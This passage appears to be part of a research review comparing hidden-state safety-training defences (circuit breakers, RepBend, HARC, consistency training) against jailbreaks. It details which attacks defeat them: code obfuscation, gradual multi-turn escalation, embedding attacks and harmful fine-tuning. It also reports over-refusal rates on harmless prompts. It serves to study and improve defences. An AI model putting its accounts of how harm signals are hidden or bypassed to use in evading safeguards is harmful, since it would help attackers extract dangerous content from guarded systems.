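HARC's hinge losses measure only two directions at each position, but its weight changes aren't confined to the two-dimensional space of harm and refusal, although Chua and colleagues describe the method as confined to that space. Gradients from the trained layers reach the weights in all the earlier layers, and the refusal-text term can change anything that affects the model's words. HARC also includes ordinary refusal training, so isolating the effect of the hidden-state losses requires a comparison with a model trained on the other terms alone.

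### What each method should cover

The last column below follows from each method's training objective and assumes that the method works as intended. "Prompt" includes the request and the template tokens after it.

| Method | Signal trained | Position | Attacks it should cover if its assumption holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | The whole hidden state on harmful text | Request and answer, layers 10 and 20 | Any attack whose answer resembles ordinary harmful answers, including forced openings and many harm-hiding attacks |
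| RepBend | The whole hidden state on harmful text, from layer 20 upwards | Left open, probably mainly the answer | The same attacks, and disguises similar to those in its training data |
| Latent adversarial training | No named signal; refusal has to survive a bounded disturbance | Prompt, four layers | Suffixes, templates and personas that shift the prompt's hidden states only moderately |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | Refusal without the refusal direction | Harmful requests, with the direction from the last token of the user's turn | Refusal-only jailbreaks, mainly suffixes, templates and personas |
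| HARC | The harmfulness and refusal signals together | Last instruction token, last template token and first 32 answer tokens | Refusal-only jailbreaks, and harm-hiding attacks whose harm appears early in the answer |

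## Do these defences hold when the attack hides the harm itself?

In 2024, circuit breakers looked close to a general defence. Zou and colleagues tested the trained models on harmful requests, sent directly and under nine attacks that the training had not covered. Averaged over these ten conditions, the training cut the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. The models' scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%.

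These averages are weak evidence about hidden harm, because most of the nine attacks leave the request readable. The largest gains were against these attacks. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the success rate of attacks that force the opening of the model's answer fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request, fell less, from 18.7% to 7.5%. On Mistral, PAIR still succeeded 23.3% of the time, more often than any other attack. None of the nine attacks was designed to disguise requests as code, and Zou and colleagues note that they focused on single-turn conversations.

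### HARC's results by type of attack

Chua and colleagues tested HARC with 100 harmful requests for each of four attacks: persuasion (PAP), PAIR, the nested fiction of DeepInception, and CodeAttack, which uses code. The scores are again GPT-4o's average ratings, from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), rescaled to 0–1.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, original | With HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B, original | With HARC |
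|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Code obfuscation (CodeAttack) | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |

Chua and colleagues call these scores attack success rates, but they are average ratings, not shares of successful attacks. A score of 0.290 could mean that 29% of the answers complied fully and the rest were refusals, or that every answer was rated about 2.2, close to the rating for a general, cautious reply. So we can't tell how many seriously harmful answers CodeAttack still obtains.

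HARC nearly eliminated three of the attacks on Llama but had little effect on CodeAttack. CodeAttack's score on Llama fell by 0.06, which might be chance. If every answer were either a complete refusal or full compliance, a score based on 100 requests would have a standard error of nearly 0.05. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because many ratings may lie in between and the same requests were used before and after training. Retraining HARC with three random seeds gave similar results, which rules out luck in the training but not in the choice of requests.

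HARC can work even when the prompt lacks a harmfulness signal. PAIR prompts had a negative harmfulness signal on the original Llama model, yet HARC cut their score by 87%. HARC also stopped nearly all persuasion attacks, which were the most likely to produce a negative harmfulness score in the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. PAIR differs from CodeAttack in two ways that might matter. PAIR prompts kept an active refusal signal, and the answers soon had high readings for harm. CodeAttack prompts had neither a harmfulness signal nor a refusal signal, and the answers had weaker harm readings.

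### How much the hidden-state losses contribute

Chua and colleagues added the parts of HARC's loss one at a time to separate the effect of its hidden-state losses from that of its ordinary refusal training. In the table below, "output losses" means the two terms that act on the model's words.

| Training | Llama: PAIR | Llama: PAP | Llama: code | Qwen: PAIR | Qwen: PAP | Qwen: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
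| None | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.350 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.417 |
| Output losses only | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.390 | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.490 |
| Plus prompt-side loss | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.270 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.270 |
| Plus answer-side loss | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.110 | 0.330 |
| Plus both (HARC) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.340 |

The output losses alone account for more than half of the improvement on PAIR and persuasion in both models. This weakens the case that HARC stops these attacks mainly by tying refusal to harm, although the hidden-state losses clearly help too.

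On CodeAttack, the output losses made both models worse. The hidden-state losses then lowered the score by 0.10 on Llama and 0.15 on Qwen, so a comparison with the original model understates their contribution.

On each model, the full method, which trains at both positions, resisted CodeAttack less well than either single-position version did. CodeAttack is the attack that suppresses both signals on the prompt, so this experiment doesn't support Chua and colleagues' conclusion that training at both positions protects against such attacks. The gaps are small enough that chance might explain them, but there is no sign that combining the two losses helps against this attack. The full method did have the lowest rate of refusing harmless XSTest prompts, at 3.5% on Llama and 2.6% on Qwen.

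### Other training methods on code obfuscation

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with several other methods on the same attack. Supervised refusal training uses the same examples as HARC but applies a loss only to the words of the answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another output-level method, trains the model to make a safe answer more likely relative to an unsafe answer to the same request. The last two columns give the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

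| Method | CodeAttack, Llama | CodeAttack, Qwen | XSTest refusals, Llama | XSTest refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | 0.417 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Supervised refusal training | 0.455 | 0.505 | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 0.157 | 0.397 | 48.8% | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.277 | 0.392 | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.295 | 0.025 | 87.8% | 100.0% |
| HARC | 0.290 | 0.340 | 3.5% | 2.6% |
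| HARC, then DPO | 0.060 | 0.190 | 10.0% | 5.7% |

Supervised refusal training made both models refuse more harmless questions and comply more with CodeAttack. This training teaches the model to refuse plainly harmful requests and help with ordinary ones, so the model may learn to treat anything that doesn't look plainly harmful as safe. It would then comply more often with harmful requests hidden in code. This is a guess, but it fits the similar rise in compliance in the experiment with the output losses.

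RepBend scored 0.025 on Qwen, but the trained model refused every harmless test prompt and could barely follow instructions, so the score doesn't count as a success against obfuscation. The result on Llama is more informative, because that model refused 87.8% of harmless XSTest prompts and still had about the same CodeAttack score as HARC. Even a model that refuses almost any question containing an alarming word may not react to the same content written as code.

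HARC followed by DPO gave the lowest CodeAttack score of any usable model, on both Llama and Qwen. Chua and colleagues slightly overstate the Llama result when they describe that model as completely robust, with refusals of harmless prompts preserved at the original level. Its CodeAttack score was still 0.060, and its refusals on CoCoNot, a second set of harmless prompts, rose to 19.5% from 7.4% in the original model. On Qwen, adding DPO to HARC lowered the CodeAttack score but raised the other three: PAIR from 0.140 to 0.350, persuasion from 0.040 to 0.270, and nested fiction from 0.010 to 0.230. Averaged over the four attacks, the combined Qwen model was about half as robust as HARC alone.

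The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the methods were trained on different data. HARC and supervised refusal training used the harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released, whereas DPO used 3,000 pairs of answers from another safety dataset. Chua and colleagues trained the circuit breakers to react to disguised requests from WildJailbreak. Training on disguised requests didn't help much, since circuit breakers scored only 0.013 lower than HARC on Llama and 0.052 higher on Qwen.

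Circuit breakers also did poorly on Qwen under attacks that don't use code. PAIR still scored 0.515 and nested fiction 0.647, slightly above the original model. Chua and colleagues had already trained this version longer and with a stronger loss than the Llama version, because the standard settings had little effect. Either the method needs more careful tuning for each model than the 2024 results suggested, or their reimplementation was weaker than the original implementation.

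### Larger models

On Llama-3.1-70B, HARC reduced the CodeAttack score from 0.688 to 0.242, and the scores for the other three attacks fell below 0.01. On Qwen-2.5-72B, the CodeAttack score fell less, from 0.632 to 0.438.

The original large models were much more vulnerable to CodeAttack than the small ones, which Chua and colleagues attribute to the large models' better understanding of adversarial prompts. The same ability might make the harm easier to detect inside the model, since a model that understands the code's purpose has more to react to. That would explain why HARC helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama more than the small one, but not why the large Qwen model improved so much less. The large-model tests also didn't include a version trained on the output losses alone, so the improvements may not be due entirely to the hidden-state losses.

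There was some cost on Qwen-2.5-72B, where refusals of harmless CoCoNot prompts rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

### Why the code prompts stayed among the benign ones

In both small models, HARC moved the prompts it defended against, DAN and PAIR, towards plain harmful requests on the plot of the harmfulness and refusal signals. Harmful answers of all three kinds lined up along a diagonal, so a higher harmfulness signal now went with a higher refusal signal. CodeAttack prompts and answers stayed grouped with benign text.

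The gradient of the cosine, given above with HARC's losses, conflicts with Chua and colleagues' explanation that their loss can only strengthen a signal that already exists. The gradient is largest when the signal is zero and shrinks only slightly as the signal grows, to 87% of its maximum at a cosine of 0.5, where the loss stops strengthening the signal.

PAIR is also a problem for their explanation that the loss can only amplify a signal that is already there. Its prompts had a negative harmfulness signal on Llama, so amplification would have made the signal more negative, but the prompts moved towards the harmful group instead.

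Missing training data is a better explanation. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful training requests included no prompts from the CodeAttack test set. That rules out only the test prompts themselves, but the training requests are mostly direct, so probably few or none were disguised as code. If there were none, the loss never acted on such prompts, and the size of its gradient on them is irrelevant.

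However, the appendix reports the same for PAIR and persuasion, and HARC stopped most of those attacks. So absence from the training data can't be the whole reason either. What matters is whether training on plain requests carries over to the attack. Suppose a small training step of size $\eta$ raises the score of a plain request $x$. To a first approximation, the score of a different prompt $x'$ changes by

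$$\Delta \cos(x') \approx \eta \; \nabla_\theta \cos(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \cos(x')$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The change is large if adjusting the same weights would raise both scores, and close to zero if the two prompts depend on different features. A persuasive rewrite is still ordinary prose about a harmful subject, so it probably shares many features with a plain request. A request in the form of a program probably shares far fewer. Nobody has measured this overlap for HARC, but it would explain why PAIR moved and CodeAttack didn't.

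Other evidence suggests that safety training often fails to carry over to new kinds of prompt. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model to refuse some categories of prompt made it more vulnerable to most of the categories left out of the training.

### Attacks spread over several messages

A multi-turn attack may contain little that triggers a defence trained on single requests. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, 2025) tested circuit breakers against Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. They ran about 20 automated attacks of up to ten turns for each of ten harmful goals. Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers. Single-turn attacks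 on the same defended model had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average.

The protection varied by topic. Circuit breakers cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal about improvised weapons, but for another about firearms the rate was 62.5% with the defence and 52.9% without it. These figures are rough because there were so few attempts per goal. An automatic judge determined which attacks had succeeded, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that its results didn't always match their criteria.

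They then carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the hidden states of the final, harmful answer. They trained a small neural network to classify answer tokens as harmful or benign, using single-turn examples from the circuit-breaker training data. It was more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind. They then kept the final answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. The more turns they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens the classifier labelled as harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same harmful content, the share of tokens labelled as harmful rose again.

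The same answer looked harmful in the model's hidden states after a direct request, but mostly benign after a long, gradual conversation. Because the words were identical, the difference must come from the context. This is a serious problem for circuit breakers, which rely on a harmful output having similar hidden states however the attacker obtained it.

Splitting the conversation into turns seems to matter little. Putting the whole earlier conversation into one user message gave almost the same readings. Hiding the model's earlier answers from its final answer made that answer look more harmful in some cases but changed little in others.

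Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have detected something other than harm, since its training examples differed so much from a Crescendo conversation. Comparing the results with harmless conversations of the same length would have helped to check this, because a long context might make any answer look more benign to a classifier trained on single exchanges.

### Does the harm signal disappear or change direction?

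Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, made that kind of comparison and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran three multi-turn attacks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each attack, they computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token of the final message by subtracting the average for harmless dialogues from the average for attack conversations. They tested how well this direction separated harmful from benign conversations built on a different set of goals.

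The separation improved as the conversations went on, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Directions computed from multi-turn conversations worked better than the one computed from single requests. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model.

The two results can both be right, because an attack can leave evidence of harm in the hidden states but move it to a direction that a single-turn defence never learned. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a classifier trained on single exchanges and found that it failed on the answers to multi-turn attacks. Husieva and Alvarez computed new directions from multi-turn conversations and found that the prompts contain usable information.

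The directions for the three attacks also differed, with low to moderate cosine similarities, and X-Teaming's was nearly perpendicular to the other two. A direction from one attack usually worked less well on another, so a defence trained on Crescendo conversations might still miss X-Teaming.

But these directions may not represent harm alone. The harmful training examples were attacks and the benign ones were ordinary dialogues, so the directions could partly reflect the style of each attack. That would also explain why they differ. Husieva and Alvarez also point out that the later messages of an attack may be more explicit. In that case, the model could be reacting more to the last message's explicit wording than to the build-up before it. However, full conversations gave better separation than the last message alone, which suggests that the earlier turns contribute. The study is correlational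 and didn't test a defence.

### Multi-turn attacks on other defences

Models that weren't trained on their hidden states are also weak against multi-turn attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested ordinary aligned models, four of which gave no harmful answers under a single-turn attack. When the attacker split the request over several messages, these four gave harmful answers between 5.0% (OLMo) and 75.7% (DeepSeek-r1) of the time, even with a monitor checking the conversation. Much of the weakness in models with circuit breakers may therefore come from the original model, although circuit breakers clearly do little to repair it.

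A defence designed for multi-turn attacks can do much better. In a test on the *MultiBreak* benchmark (2026), X-Boundary, which uses a modified form of the circuit-breaker loss, lowered the success rate of single attempts on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. A different defence, which also works on closed models, lowered it to 24.0%. The X-Boundary result is good evidence that activation-level training can help with multi-turn attacks when it is designed for them. But nearly one attempt in five still succeeded, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

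The choice of direction matters for steering as well. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that steering with an ordinary refusal direction gave reasonable protection against attackers who try many single prompts, but not against Crescendo and ActorAttack. Two broader kinds of adapter, which act on the weights or the activations, raised the rate of successful defence against these two attacks by about 15 and 30 percentage points over the undefended model. They used directions perpendicular to those for simple refusals. Strengthening the ordinary refusal direction is therefore unlikely to be enough when the conversation never activates it.

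### Attackers who can inspect or retrain the model

All but two of the attacks so far use only text. Two of the nine attacks in the 2024 circuit-breaker tests altered the input embeddings or hidden states directly, and they succeeded less than 10% of the time on the defended Llama-3-8B. But Schwinn and Geisler showed in 2024 that attacks optimised on the input embeddings can defeat circuit breakers. Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC against attackers who know how it works, so its low scores on PAIR and persuasion apply only to existing versions of those attacks.

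One test let the attacker retrain the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC completely. Circuit breakers kept some protection up to about 400 examples. The attack's success rate against RepBend stayed at zero, but only because the model still refused nearly everything.

Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's fragility to its narrow target. They argue that an attacker needs to disturb only the few dimensions that HARC changed, whereas circuit breakers change the whole hidden state. This may be part of the reason, but supervised refusal training has no such target and collapsed after a similar number of examples. Fragility under fine-tuning may just be normal for safety training that doesn't specifically guard against it.

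### Remedies for hidden harm

Chua and colleagues propose including disguised requests when computing the harmfulness and refusal directions. This should help a detector. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard detected far more of an unfamiliar kind of harmful text after they added about 50 examples of it to the reference set. The benefit to HARC is less clear, because HARC uses the directions only to set the training target. If it still trains only on plain requests, the loss will move their activations towards a new target but may leave those of disguised requests unchanged. The training data probably needs to include disguised requests as well.

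A single average direction could also fit poorly as developers add more types of attack. If the harmful prompts of $n$ attack types lie along $n$ perpendicular directions, the average of those directions has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each one. With five types, the similarity is 0.45, so even a hidden state that lay entirely along its own attack's direction would fall short of HARC's required score of 0.5. Real directions overlap more than this, but the low similarities that Husieva and Alvarez found suggest that the problem isn't only theoretical. Using several directions would avoid it, but would also create more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

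Developers who train on answers don't need to anticipate every disguise. Of the HARC versions tested on Llama, the one with only the answer-side loss had the lowest CodeAttack score, at 0.220. However, that loss covers only the first 32 tokens of the answer, and a code attack's harmful content may begin later. With DeepAlign, a code attack on Llama-3-8B had a 0% success rate, which is stronger evidence for answer-side training than anything in the HARC results. Multi-turn attacks may be harder to stop this way, because a harmful answer can look benign after a long conversation.

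More output training is the simplest remedy, but the results depend heavily on the kind of training and the model. Training on refusal examples made CodeAttack more effective on both small models. DPO after HARC nearly stopped CodeAttack on Llama but made the Qwen model worse overall.

Another approach is to train the model to treat a disguised request as it would treat the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of this idea on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both start from pairs of prompts, one plain and one with jailbreak text around it. In the output version, the original model answers the plain prompt, and the researchers train the model to give the same answer to the jailbreak. In the activation version, they train its hidden states on the jailbreak to match the original model's hidden states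 on the plain prompt:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\text{new}}^{t,l}(x_{\text{jailbreak}}) - h_{\text{orig}}^{t,l}(x_{\text{plain}}) \big\rVert^2$$

The average runs over all layers $l$ and over the tokens $t$ that the two prompts share at the end. This loss doesn't need a harmfulness direction or a label for harm. If the original model represents the plain request as harmful, training carries that representation over to the jailbreak along with the rest of the hidden state. The loss would especially suit attacks that hide harm, because the jailbreak prompt doesn't have to show any sign of harm before training.

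The restriction to shared tokens is a weakness here. Irpan and colleagues found that matching hidden states at every position made training unstable, so they matched them only on the identical text at the end of both prompts. When an attack adds a persona before the request, this shared text can include the whole request. When an attack rewrites the request as code, the two prompts may share only the closing template tokens, so the loss can act only on those. Developers would also have to produce examples of each disguise, as they would for the other methods.

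Training on outputs and training on hidden states both started from the same kind of paired prompts, and both reduced jailbreaks, but training on outputs reduced them more. The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.
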